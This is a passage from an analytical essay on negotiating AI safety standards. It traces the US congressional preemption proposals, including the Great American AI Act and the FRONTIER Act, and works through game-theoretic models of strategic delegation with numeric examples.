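In 2025 Congress considered a proposal close to the second row of the linkage table, a national rule alone. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, without a federal safety standard to replace those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

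The vote fits the theory, but the opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The moratorium was also much longer and broader than later proposals, so the missing safety standard was only one reason to oppose it. The Senate version did link preemption to new broadband money for states, but that evidently wasn't enough.

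The Trump administration then tried to get similar results without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws. The White House also lobbied against individual bills. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican's AI transparency bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

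These efforts affect how much developers will concede for preemption. If the executive could block state laws alone, developers would get the 7 anyway and have no reason to accept a safety standard in exchange. By June 2026, however, the administration's push had stalled in the courts, and only Congress could offer preemption that was likely to last.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, proposed the trade in full. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, had two more supporters from each party. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main duties for large frontier developers, meaning those with over $500 million in annual revenue:

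- They must publish a safety plan that covers the most severe risks.
- They must hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems.
- Before releasing a model, they must disclose which risks they assessed, what they found and what they did about it.
- They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. Trahan's office said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft doesn't distinguish this from preemption.

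The transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The matching expiry date solves part of the commitment problem, since developers wouldn't still be bound by the duties after losing the relief. But without renewal, the public would get only three years of audits.

The draft contained much more than this trade. It would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with $100 million a year for three years, protect whistleblowers, increase penalties for AI-assisted fraud, and pay for research on jobs and AI education. It would also extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Disputes over the federal cybersecurity agency had already delayed a long-term renewal of that law, so including the extension exposed the draft to a conflict unrelated to frontier models.

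#### Who opposed it

Most published criticism from safety groups and unions was about preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. The president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, also welcomed serious regulation but rejected any attempt to "tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

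State legislators had the most direct reason to object, because they would lose power and were not part of the negotiation. On June 16, a group of 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge a wider range of state laws. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill the White House had opposed. He later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

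Trahan also risked conflict with her own party's leaders, who were preparing a separate AI agenda for the midterm elections. Industry groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

It's unclear whether the public would have gained from the trade, because nobody has a reliable estimate of what preemption is worth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a projection that depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also measures a benefit to the government, so it gives little indication of how much developers would concede.

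### Eleven bills and the FRONTIER Act

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it into 11 bills instead, and in July the House Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December.

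The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, which the same six sponsors introduced on July 23. Scott Peters, one of its Democratic sponsors, credited comments from researchers and civil society with making the bill better and more targeted (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill differs from the June draft in several ways. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes annual audits, whereas the draft required one every six months. The largest developers would also need continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on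 a full one. Violating it could cost $10 million per violation per day.

Preemption became narrower. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, but they would keep their general laws and their rules on the use of AI. California's law on training data would therefore probably survive this clause. However, the summary mentions no three-year limit, so the narrower preemption might last longer.

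Developers also get a less noticed concession. The emergency power would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore know which official could stop a release, on what grounds and for how long, and could challenge the order in court.

The bill's coverage may also shrink over time. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach, according to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Commerce Department raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing power, more of those models will fall outside the rules, while the limits on state law remain.

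Some parts of the bill resemble the menu in the veto model. The government would set minimum requirements for safety plans, and each developer would choose its own risk thresholds and methods above that minimum. The secretary would also choose whether to use the emergency power. That discretion could make the bill easier for a president to sign, but a secretary who disliked regulation could leave the power unused.

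### What splitting the package gained and lost

The split let some less disputed proposals move forward, because the Science Committee could approve research and education bills without first resolving the argument over state safety laws. The split also reduced the number of committees that had to consider the safety rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce as well as Science.

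But the safety rules were now separate from more popular proposals, so a member who wanted money for AI education no longer had to support audits to get it. The sponsors' plan to recombine the bills would restore that pressure, but also the risk that one dispute would block all of them. If Congress passed only the popular bills, it would have fewer concessions left to offer in exchange for the safety rules.

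The split removed the additional issues but kept the central trade of safety for preemption, since the FRONTIER Act contains both. No chamber has voted on that trade, so its advantage over preemption alone is still untested. The bill's six sponsors come from two parties, which shows that the trade can attract some support on both sides, but six is far short of a majority.

#### From a ceiling to a floor

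After Democrats won the House in November 2026, Trahan began to change the terms of the trade. On November 19 she released an outline under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. The law would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

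This "floor preemption" answers the states' main objection, but it gives developers much less. Suppose it saves a developer 2 instead of 7, because the strictest states can still set their own rules. The package then leaves the developer with 2 − 6 = −4, so the developer would now support the bill only if it expected something worse without it. If the alternative is a law that costs the developer 9, it would have to expect at least a 44% chance of that law passing.

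The Democratic majorities may make such a threat believable. Developers' opposition could still matter, because they can lobby Congress and a president who has shown little interest in new rules. Without Obernolte's support, Trahan would also find it harder to win the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says the industry wants one consistent standard and that preemption isn't a goal in itself. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then lose little if federal law preempted their own, and companies would come closer to having a single set of rules, but developers would face a stricter federal standard.

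Trahan has not released the full text of the new version. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). As chair, he would have considerable influence over whether a new FRONTIER Act gets a hearing and how much preemption it contains.

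## Why appoint a negotiator who wants a deal less than you do?

The examples so far assume that each negotiator wants what its principal wants. But companies and governments choose their negotiators, and they can sometimes get better terms by sending someone less eager for an agreement than they are. Economists call this strategic delegation and call such a negotiator a reluctant delegate.

In the running example, the safety standard costs the developer 6 and is worth 10 to the public, no law is pending, and an equal split gives each side a gain of 2. Suppose the developer sends a delegate who dislikes outside testing and treats the standard as costing 8. The negotiators then see a surplus of 10 − 8 = 2. The delegate gets half of it, so the authority pays 8 + 1 = 9. The developer's real cost is still 6, so it gains 9 − 6 = 3 and the public gains 10 − 9 = 1.

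A developer that exaggerates its costs can get a similar result, but only if the authority believes the exaggeration. A reluctant delegate works even if the authority knows that the developer's true cost is 6, because the authority has to reach a deal with someone who would refuse anything below 8.

### The advantage of being unable to concede

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which considered negotiations where a range of terms would suit both sides better than no deal. Each side would accept its worst terms in that range if it had to, and the other side knows this. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He argued that the advantage goes to the side that can make it impossible, or very damaging, for itself to give way.

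His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

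The bet's weakness is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. A commitment is therefore stronger if the people who could release the buyer are hard to reach or have no reason to agree.

Appointing a delegate is a more common way to achieve the same thing. A board of directors might authorise its agent to pay $16,000 and then not meet again for several months, so the agent cannot offer more in the meantime. The principal can also choose a delegate who has their own reasons to hold firm. A driver who threatens to go to court over an accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases. An attorney general who expects to settle with several AI developers is arguably in the insurer's position, since a lenient settlement with one would encourage the others to ask for the same terms.

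The tactic can also go wrong. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who negotiate by post and whose offers are final once signed. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller is signing at $19,000, they lose a sale that both wanted. Union leaders take a similar risk when they persuade their members that the company can afford a $2 raise. Management may offer more because it can see that the leaders can't accept $1.60. But if the company can't pay $2, the leaders can no longer prevent a strike.

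### When both sides appoint reluctant delegates

*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) models a case Schelling did not work out, in which both parties choose their negotiators strategically and at the same time. Unless the parties have identical tastes, each appoints someone whose tastes differ from its own. One party may gain while the other loses, but often both lose.

Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, points out that in Jones's model delegation can never leave both parties better off than negotiating for themselves. Two principals who bargain directly already reach an efficient agreement, meaning that neither can do better without the other doing worse. If their delegates agree on anything different, at least one principal must be worse off.

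Segendorff's model has two countries that each divide their resources between a private good, such as health care, and a shared good, such as lower carbon emissions. Each country's principal picks a delegate from its citizens, who differ in how much they care about the shared good. If the talks fail, the principals make their own decisions. In a numerical example with two identical countries, both principals choose delegates who care less about the shared good than they do.

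| | Resources each country spends on the shared good | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate | 90% | 1.340 |
| Delegates negotiate | 86% | 1.327 |

The two principals lose about a fifth of what they could gain by negotiating when they appoint reluctant delegates. They still do better than they would without talks, but this changes if the delegates also control what happens if talks break down.

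The losses can be much larger. In *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, Harstad (2024) describes countries that all benefit from each other's clean-up, while each bears the rising cost of its own. Suppose there are two countries, and each unit of clean-up by either one is worth 1 to each of them. A country acting alone cleans up until the next unit would cost it 1. If the countries cooperate, each continues until the next unit would cost it 2, because that unit benefits both.

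But voters in each country would still prefer to stop when the next unit costs 1 and let the other country do more. They can arrange this by electing a leader who thinks each unit costs 1 more than it does. That leader negotiates in good faith and agrees to stop when the next unit seems to cost 2, though it actually costs 1. When both countries elect such leaders, the agreement requires only what they would have done without it.

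Harstad notes that this exact cancellation is specific to the model. *Cross-border externalities and cooperation among representative democracies* (Loeper, 2017) also finds that cooperation leads voters to elect politicians who care less about the shared good. Cooperation still helps if demand for that good is sufficiently convex, meaning that it falls steeply at low prices and more slowly at high ones. Nobody has estimated the demand curve for AI safety, so although reluctant delegates can destroy the gains from an agreement in these models, we don't know how much they would destroy in this field.

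### Do payments make the problem worse?

A side payment can persuade a party to accept a project it would otherwise refuse. But Harstad's *Do Side Payments Help?* shows that when side payments are possible, each principal also has a reason to appoint a delegate who values the project less, because that delegate will obtain a larger payment or make a smaller one. These delegates then reject some projects that are worth doing.

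Harstad proves that payments do more harm than good when the parties have similar interests and the project's typical value and its uncertainty are both large. With more than two parties, cooperation declines whether or not they can pay each other.

The same problem arises when the developer receives a concession, such as preemption, instead of money. A developer's delegate who seems indifferent to the deal may get broader preemption from Congress, just as a reluctant seller may get a higher price.

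#### A simplified model

This simplified model illustrates Harstad's result but is not the one he used. A developer and an authority expect to negotiate over a future safety project. Their combined gain from it, X, is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 8, and they must choose their delegates before they learn its value.

Ideally, they would carry out every project with a positive X. Two thirds of projects qualify, and those are worth 4 on average, so the expected joint gain would be ⅔ × 4 = 2.67.

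Suppose the parties can pay each other. The developer's delegate undervalues the project by *a*, and the authority's delegate undervalues it by *b*. The delegates therefore see a joint gain of X − *a* − *b*. They agree if this is positive, and they split it equally. The developer receives its delegate's half plus the amount *a* that the delegate overlooked:

*developer's payoff = (X − a − b)/2 + a = (X + a − b)/2*

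Each extra unit of reluctance therefore earns the developer 0.5, but only if the delegates reach a deal. A more reluctant delegate also rejects more projects, so the developer has to weigh better terms against a lower chance of a deal.

The chance of a deal is (8 − *a* − *b*)/12. If the developer increases *a* slightly, it gains half of the increase in all those cases. It also loses the projects that were only just acceptable, where X equals *a* + *b*. Each of those would have given the developer a payoff of *a*, and they occur with a probability of 1/12 per unit of X. The developer should stop when the gain equals the loss. After cancelling the 12s, the first-order condition is:

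*½(8 − a − b) = a*

The authority faces the same condition with *b* on the right-hand side, so *a* and *b* must be equal. Substituting gives 8 − 2*a* = 2*a*, so *a* = 2. Each principal appoints a delegate who values the project 2 less than the principal does.

The delegates then agree only if X is at least 4. One third of projects pass, with an average value of 6, so the expected joint gain falls from 2.67 to 2.00. The parties lose the less valuable half of all worthwhile projects, so they lose only a quarter of the possible gains.

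The next table compares these reluctant delegates with faithful ones, who value the project exactly as their principals do.

| | Authority's delegate is faithful | Authority's delegate is reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's delegate is faithful | Each side gets 1.33 | Developer 0.75, authority 1.75 |
| Developer's delegate is reluctant | Developer 1.75, authority 0.75 | Each side gets 1.00 |

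The developer and the authority face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by appointing a reluctant delegate, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither appointed one than if both did.

#### The same project without payments

Now suppose the parties cannot pay each other and each can only accept or veto the project. One gains X/2 + *h* and the other gains X/2 − *h*, so *h* measures how unequally the project affects them.

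A reluctant delegate is useless here, since there are no better terms to win. The delegate could only veto a project that the principal wanted. Each side therefore does best with a faithful delegate, and the project goes ahead if the party with less to gain still gains something. That requires X to be at least 2*h*. For any *h* up to 4:

*expected joint gain = (64 − 4h²)/24*

| *h* | Smallest X that both sides accept without payments | Joint gain without payments | Joint gain with payments |
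|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 2.00 |

Payments raise the joint gain only if *h* is greater than 2. Below that, the parties lose more from reluctant delegates than they gain from being able to compensate each other.

The other two conditions in Harstad's result also appear in this model. If the highest possible value of X is U, each principal's delegate undervalues the project by U/4, and payments help only if *h* is greater than U/4. Raising the project's average value from 2 to 4, so that it ranges from −2 to 10, raises the cut-off from 2 to 2.5. Keeping the average at 2 but widening the range to between −8 and 12 raises the cut-off from 2 to 3.

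Uncertainty matters because principals can't tailor a delegate's reluctance to a value they don't know. If they knew the project was worth between 5 and 8, each could send a delegate who undervalued it by 2.5, and the delegates would still agree every time. Payments would then do no damage. This suggests that reluctant delegates are a bigger problem for a novel safeguard of doubtful value than for one everyone knows is worthwhile.

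The parties may also disagree about whether to allow payments. When *h* is 1, the side with more to gain from the project expects 1.75 without payments, and the other side expects 0.75. With payments, each expects 1.00. A ban on payments would increase the total, but the side with less to gain would oppose it. If both sides know in advance which of them has less to gain, they both prefer a ban only when *h* is below about 0.54. In a safety negotiation, the developer usually knows that it bears the costs, so it will probably ask for payments even when they reduce the joint gain.

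#### Evidence from climate models

*The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* (Arvaniti and Habla, 2020) finds a similar effect in a separate model of climate policy. It compares agreements that let countries trade emissions permits with agreements that give each country a fixed cap. Trading normally involves a payment from one country to the other. In the model, governments appoint less environmentally minded delegates when trading is possible, because each wants a better position in the negotiations over permits.

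A country can end up worse off with the carbon market than with no agreement, although total emissions are lower. Arvaniti and Habla conclude that, for realistic combinations of costs and benefits, fixed caps are a more promising way to reach a deal that benefits both countries. Economists usually favour trading, especially between countries with very different costs of cutting emissions, because it moves the cuts to wherever they are cheapest.

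The pattern is more complicated than in Harstad's result. Trading benefits both countries if one cares at least three times as much about climate damage as the other, but also if they are nearly identical, presumably because the payments between them are then small. In these cases, Arvaniti and Habla compare trading to having no agreement, while Harstad compares agreements with payments to agreements without them. Arvaniti and Habla's main results also depend on the delegates staying in charge if the talks fail.

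Evidence from real appointments is harder to interpret. Arvaniti and Habla suggest that two of Donald Trump's nominees for environmental posts, a coal lobbyist and a former Texas official who had called carbon dioxide the "gas of life", could be seen as signals of this kind. But a president who simply opposed climate policy would have chosen the same people. Schelling warned that observers can seldom tell whether someone is using such a tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. These results therefore remain theoretical, and nobody has measured how much reluctant delegates affect negotiations over AI.

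### Can a threat do the work of a payment?

In the running example, the public gains 10 and the joint gain is 4, so *h* is 10 minus half of 4, or 8. This is far above the cut-off of 2. A project that affects the parties so unequally will never pass without a payment, so the authority has to accept that payments encourage the parties to appoint reluctant delegates.

Suppose each side now appoints a delegate who undervalues the agreement by 2. The developer's delegate treats the cost as 8 instead of 6, and the authority's delegate treats the benefit as 8 instead of 10. They see no surplus and only just agree, on a transfer of 8. If the true cost were 7, they would reject a standard with a real surplus of 3.

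A credible threat of legislation makes the parties' interests more similar. If the law from the earlier example, worth 8 to the public and −9 to the developer, has an 80% chance of passing, the public can expect 6.4 without an agreement and the developer −7.2. Signing therefore gains the public 3.6 and the developer 1.2, for a joint gain of 4.8, and *h* falls to 1.2.

More generally, if the chance of a law is *p*:

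*h = 8 − 8.5p*

| Chance of a law | *h* | Would payments raise the expected joint gain? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | Yes |
| 50% | 3.75 | Yes |
| 67% | 2.33 | Yes |
| 80% | 1.2 | No |

The cut-off of 2 corresponds to a 71% chance of a law. The calculation keeps the original range of project values, although the threat of a clumsy law also makes an agreement that avoids it slightly more valuable. At an 80% chance of a law, including this effect raises the cut-off from 2 to 2.2, which doesn't change the answer.

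A credible threat can therefore replace a payment without rewarding a party for being reluctant. This inference combines the simplified delegation model with the earlier model of legislative threats. Harstad did not prove it, and no one has observed it in negotiations with AI developers.

The developer may still stall in the hope of a payment because, with *h* at 1.2, it expects about 0.65 from take-it-or-leave-it projects, compared with 1.00 if payments are possible. A possible remedy, based on Schelling's argument, is to deny the authority the power to pay. A regulator with no budget for incentives and no influence over preemption can refuse such requests convincingly. The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI were in roughly this position, because their main concession was to agree not to object to the restructuring themselves.

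A pending law also changes who counts as a reluctant delegate for the public. If no law is possible, only someone who cares less about the safety standard would value the agreement less than the public does. If a law is likely, the reluctant delegate may instead be someone who wants strict regulation and would be happy to see the talks fail. Suppose the public and the authority's negotiator both value the agreement at 10, but the public values the law at 8 and the negotiator values it at 10. With an 80% chance of a law, the negotiator gains only 2 from signing, while the public gains 3.6. If the parties can make payments, such a negotiator would get better terms than a moderate one, but would also reject more agreements that the public would have liked.

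### How much depends on the assumptions?

#### A fixed standard

The case against payments depends heavily on the project being a yes-or-no choice. The countries in Segendorff's model and in Harstad's 2024 chapter don't pay each other, but their principals still appoint reluctant delegates. The delegates negotiate how much each country will contribute, and a tougher delegate can reduce their own country's contribution.

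A developer could do the same in talks about the length of a test. If the authority rules out payments but will consider anything from one to six weeks of testing, a reluctant delegate can still win a shorter test. To remove the incentive to appoint one, the authority would also have to fix the length in advance. The talks would then be less flexible, and a standard slightly too strict for the developer would lead to no agreement.

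#### Equal division of the gains

The equal split is less important. Suppose the developer's delegate is a stronger bargainer and gets three quarters of whatever gain the two delegates see. The developer then wants a delegate who undervalues the project by only 1, while the authority makes up for its smaller share by choosing one who undervalues it by 3. The delegates' combined reluctance is still 4, so the same projects fail and the joint gain is still 2.00.

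*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) gives some support for rules of this type. Its model is based on Schelling's idea that a bargainer who backs down from a demand suffers a loss. When that loss becomes extremely large, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately and divide the gains according to the Kalai solution, which keeps the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion.

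#### When the principals choose

The parties in the model choose their delegates before they know the project's value, X. If they knew X, each could choose exactly how much to demand. Suppose X is 6. If both send delegates who undervalue the project by 3, the delegates are just willing to agree, and each side gains 3. If one delegate undervalues it by 4 and the other by 2, they also agree, and the sides gain 4 and 2. So if the parties knew X, every worthwhile project could in principle go ahead.

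The danger is that both sides will demand 4. Harstad's 2024 chapter describes a similar problem, in which two countries each decide how hard it should be to get an agreement ratified at home. If they know exactly which demands are compatible, many outcomes are possible. If they are slightly unsure, the result is close to an equal split. If they are very unsure, the talks may fail, because each country has an incentive to ask for more even though that makes failure more likely.

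*Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) explains why it is often realistic to assume that delegates are chosen early. Political representatives serve for a long time and deal with many projects, so voters must choose them before knowing what those projects will be. This assumption is reasonable for an elected attorney general. It fits a developer less well, since a company can hire a lawyer or lobbyist for a single negotiation after estimating the costs. The paper also shows that majority voting can reverse the incentive to appoint a reluctant delegate, because an enthusiastic one is more likely to be part of the winning coalition.

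#### Replacing a delegate

Both principals want the projects that fail in the model. If X is 3, each principal would gain 1.5 from an agreement that their delegates refuse. The principals therefore have a strong reason to dismiss the delegates and sign the deal themselves.

Appointing a reluctant delegate works only if the principal would find it difficult or embarrassing to intervene. Otherwise, the other side will wait for the principal to step in. This is why Schelling emphasised instructions that are hard to change, and why the board in his example could not meet for several months. A developer's board can usually replace a negotiator within days, so a threat to walk away is more convincing if it comes from a chief executive whom the board is unwilling to lose. Voters, by contrast, generally have to wait for an election to replace an attorney general. The other side also needs to know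 what the delegate wants, or it has no reason to offer better terms.

#### The delegate's other duties

In the simplified model, the only drawback of appointing a reluctant delegate is that some deals fail. But many delegates have other responsibilities. In one version of his model of voting rules, Harstad considers ministers who negotiate internationally and also make decisions at home. A minister with extreme views will make worse decisions at home, so voters choose someone whose views are closer to their own when the minister makes more domestic decisions.

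Adding a loss like this to the simplified model improves the result for both principals. Suppose a delegate who undervalues the project by *b* also makes poor decisions elsewhere that reduce the principal's payoff by *b*²/12. Each principal then chooses a delegate who undervalues the project by 1 instead of 2, and the delegates accept any project worth at least 2. The joint gain rises from 2.00 to 2.50, or to 2.33 after subtracting the losses from poor decisions.

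A lobbyist whose only task is to negotiate one agreement is an especially attractive choice for a developer that wants a reluctant negotiator. A chief safety officer would be a worse choice, because someone who undervalues outside testing in negotiations would probably also undervalue it when running the company's own tests.

A reluctant negotiator is the wrong person to carry out the agreement. Harstad (2024) explains that a country can make its promises more credible by putting someone in charge of compliance who finds the promised action less burdensome than the country as a whole does. If a reluctant delegate will also be responsible for compliance, the other side will expect violations and offer less in return. A developer could avoid this by sending a tough negotiator but putting a committed safety team in charge of the tests. The authority would then need some assurance that the developer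 won't replace the team after getting what it bargained for.

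## When does a negotiator's mandate change the outcome?

A reluctant negotiator gets better terms only if the other side believes that a worse offer would fail. That belief depends largely on the negotiator's mandate, meaning the instructions, limits and rewards that the principal sets. In the running example, a developer's board might tell its lawyer to refuse any transfer below 8 for a safety standard that costs the company 6. The instruction helps the board if the authority knows about it and expects it to last. It can hurt the board if the lawyer has too much power, or if the limit rules out terms that both sides would have liked.

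### Can the other side see the mandate?

If the board gives its instruction in secret, the authority offers what it would have offered anyway, say 7. The lawyer refuses, and the board loses a deal that would have left it 1 better off. Announcing the instruction doesn't help much if the authority can't check it, because the board could announce 8 and privately authorise 7.

Michael Katz argued in 1991 that a contract the other side cannot observe has no value as a commitment. In 1997, Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai identified conditions under which an unobserved delegate can still affect the outcome of an ultimatum game, where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

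Authorities have good reason to distrust such announcements. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an ultimatum experiment in which the proposer could hand the decision to a third party, and the recipient could not verify who had made it. Many proposers decided themselves and then claimed that the third party had.

Whether the other side can see a mandate also affects what the principal should write into it. In *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, a seller hires an intermediary to deal with a buyer. Simple linear pay is best for the seller when the contract has no value as a commitment, but when it does, the seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying commission only above it. A public authority can often make such a limit visible by putting it in a statute, whereas a company's instructions to its lawyers are normally confidential.

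#### An unpredictable delegate

A principal can also benefit from a delegate whose views nobody knows. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) models a principal who receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can send a delegate with no track record. The delegate may be tougher or softer than the principal, but is no tougher on average.

A simplified version uses the numbers from the running example. The authority makes the offer, so without a delegate it pays the developer exactly 6 and keeps the whole surplus of 4. Now the developer sends someone who is equally likely to treat the cost as 6 + *a* or 6 − *a*. The authority can pay 6 + *a*, which either type accepts, or gamble on 6 − *a*, which only the softer type accepts. It plays safe if:

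*4 − a ≥ ½(4 + a)*

This holds when *a* is at most 1.33.

| *a* | Authority's offer | Chance of a deal | Developer's expected gain | Public's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| 1.33 | 7.33 | 100% | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | −1 | 3 |

The authority has to offer more when it is slightly uncertain about what the developer's delegate will accept, but when it is too uncertain, it risks a lower offer instead. The delegate may then accept a deal that is bad for the developer.

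Lamprecht and Thum also let the parties choose how much of the public good to provide. The principal never picks so much uncertainty that the talks might fail, so the parties always agree. But each unit now looks more expensive to the side making the offer, so it asks for less of the good than would be best for both sides. In a safety negotiation, this would mean fewer weeks of testing.

The result still requires the authority to know that the delegate is unpredictable. It also depends on who makes the offer, because a party that can already make a final offer has all the bargaining power in this model and gains nothing from an unpredictable delegate.

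### Can the principal change its mind?

A lawyer's instruction to hold out for a set minimum is less convincing if the board can authorise a lower one by phone during a break. In 2001, Helmut Bester and József Sákovics modelled a seller whose intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate his contract with the seller. They found that delegation keeps some of its value as a commitment because the interruption takes time.

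The principal might also bypass the delegate. In Kosterina (2020), *Delegated Bargaining*, an outside party makes all the offers, and in each round the principal either sends a delegate or negotiates in person. Only the delegate knows how much the agreement would cost to carry out.

If the principal could promise to use the delegate in every round, the outside party would make a generous offer immediately. It would take each refusal as a sign that the delegate's costs were high, so it would eventually have to raise its offer anyway, and it would lose by waiting. But a principal who can step in will do so after enough refusals, so the outside party has a reason to keep its offers low and wait for the principal.

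Kosterina proves that a principal who decides each round whether to use a delegate always gains less from the delegate than one who could delegate permanently. The possibility that the principal will bypass the delegate can also cause long delays. Any benefit from delegating comes early in the talks, so a principal whose delegate has been stuck for months is probably gaining nothing from delegating.

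Kosterina's main example is the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, which made little progress while Iran's negotiators shared the Supreme Leader's views. After Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013, he put Javad Zarif in charge of the talks, and the parties reached a deal in 2015. The model predicts that a delegate who is keener to agree can end a delay like this. But this is a single case, and other things changed over those years, including the sanctions on Iran.

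### How much should the delegate decide?

Some delegates only negotiate, while others also decide what their side does if the talks fail. In Segendorff's example of two countries that share a public good, reluctant delegates still left both principals better off than they would have been without talks, as long as the principals themselves decided what to do if the talks failed.

Letting delegates decide what their country does if talks fail makes the result much worse. A delegate who cares little about the shared good would spend little on it after a breakdown. The other country has more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes more. Both principals see this advantage and appoint delegates who care less about the shared good.

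Segendorff measures preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means less interest in the shared good. When both principals are at 0.2, they choose delegates at 0.28 if the delegates only negotiate, and at 0.5 if the delegates also control the fallback. In the second case, both principals are worse off than they would have been without talks. Each country spends 75% of its resources on the shared good instead of 80%, and each principal's payoff is 1.223 instead of 1.278.

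In a second essay, Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to hand over. They hand over all of it, even though this leaves at least one of them worse off than if neither could delegate. A chief executive has this kind of power when they both negotiate a testing agreement and decide how much testing the company does without an agreement, unlike a lawyer who must report back to the board.

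#### When more authority helps

*Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2022) describes a case where delegates should have more authority. In the model, identical countries decide whether to join a climate agreement and then set their emissions. Members must take account of a set fraction of the damage they cause one another. More countries are willing to join when this fraction is low, because each member has to do less.

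If principals decide whether to join and only then appoint delegates to set emissions, a lenient agreement still attracts few members. Suppose the agreement asks members to count half of the damage. Each member's principal appoints a delegate who cares twice as much about the damage as the principal does, because this forces the other members to give that country's losses more weight. The doubling cancels the halving, so joining is as demanding as if the agreement had counted all of the damage, and only a few countries join.

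The result changes if the principals appoint delegates first and let them decide whether to join. A lenient enough agreement attracts every delegate. The principals expect this, so they choose delegates who care more about the damage, to offset the leniency. Every country joins, and together they cut emissions by as much as the principals would ideally want.

In Segendorff's model, delegates bargain over contributions, so the extra authority to control the fallback gives them a threat they can use to seek better terms. In Spycher and Winkler's model, delegates choose whether to accept a fixed formula, so they cannot win better terms by threatening to do less.

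This suggests that a developer could safely let a committed safety officer decide whether to sign a code with fixed terms. When the terms are still being negotiated, the board should keep control of what happens if the talks fail. This inference is tentative because Spycher and Winkler assume identical countries, fully known preferences and a self-enforcing agreement.

### Does someone else have to approve the deal?

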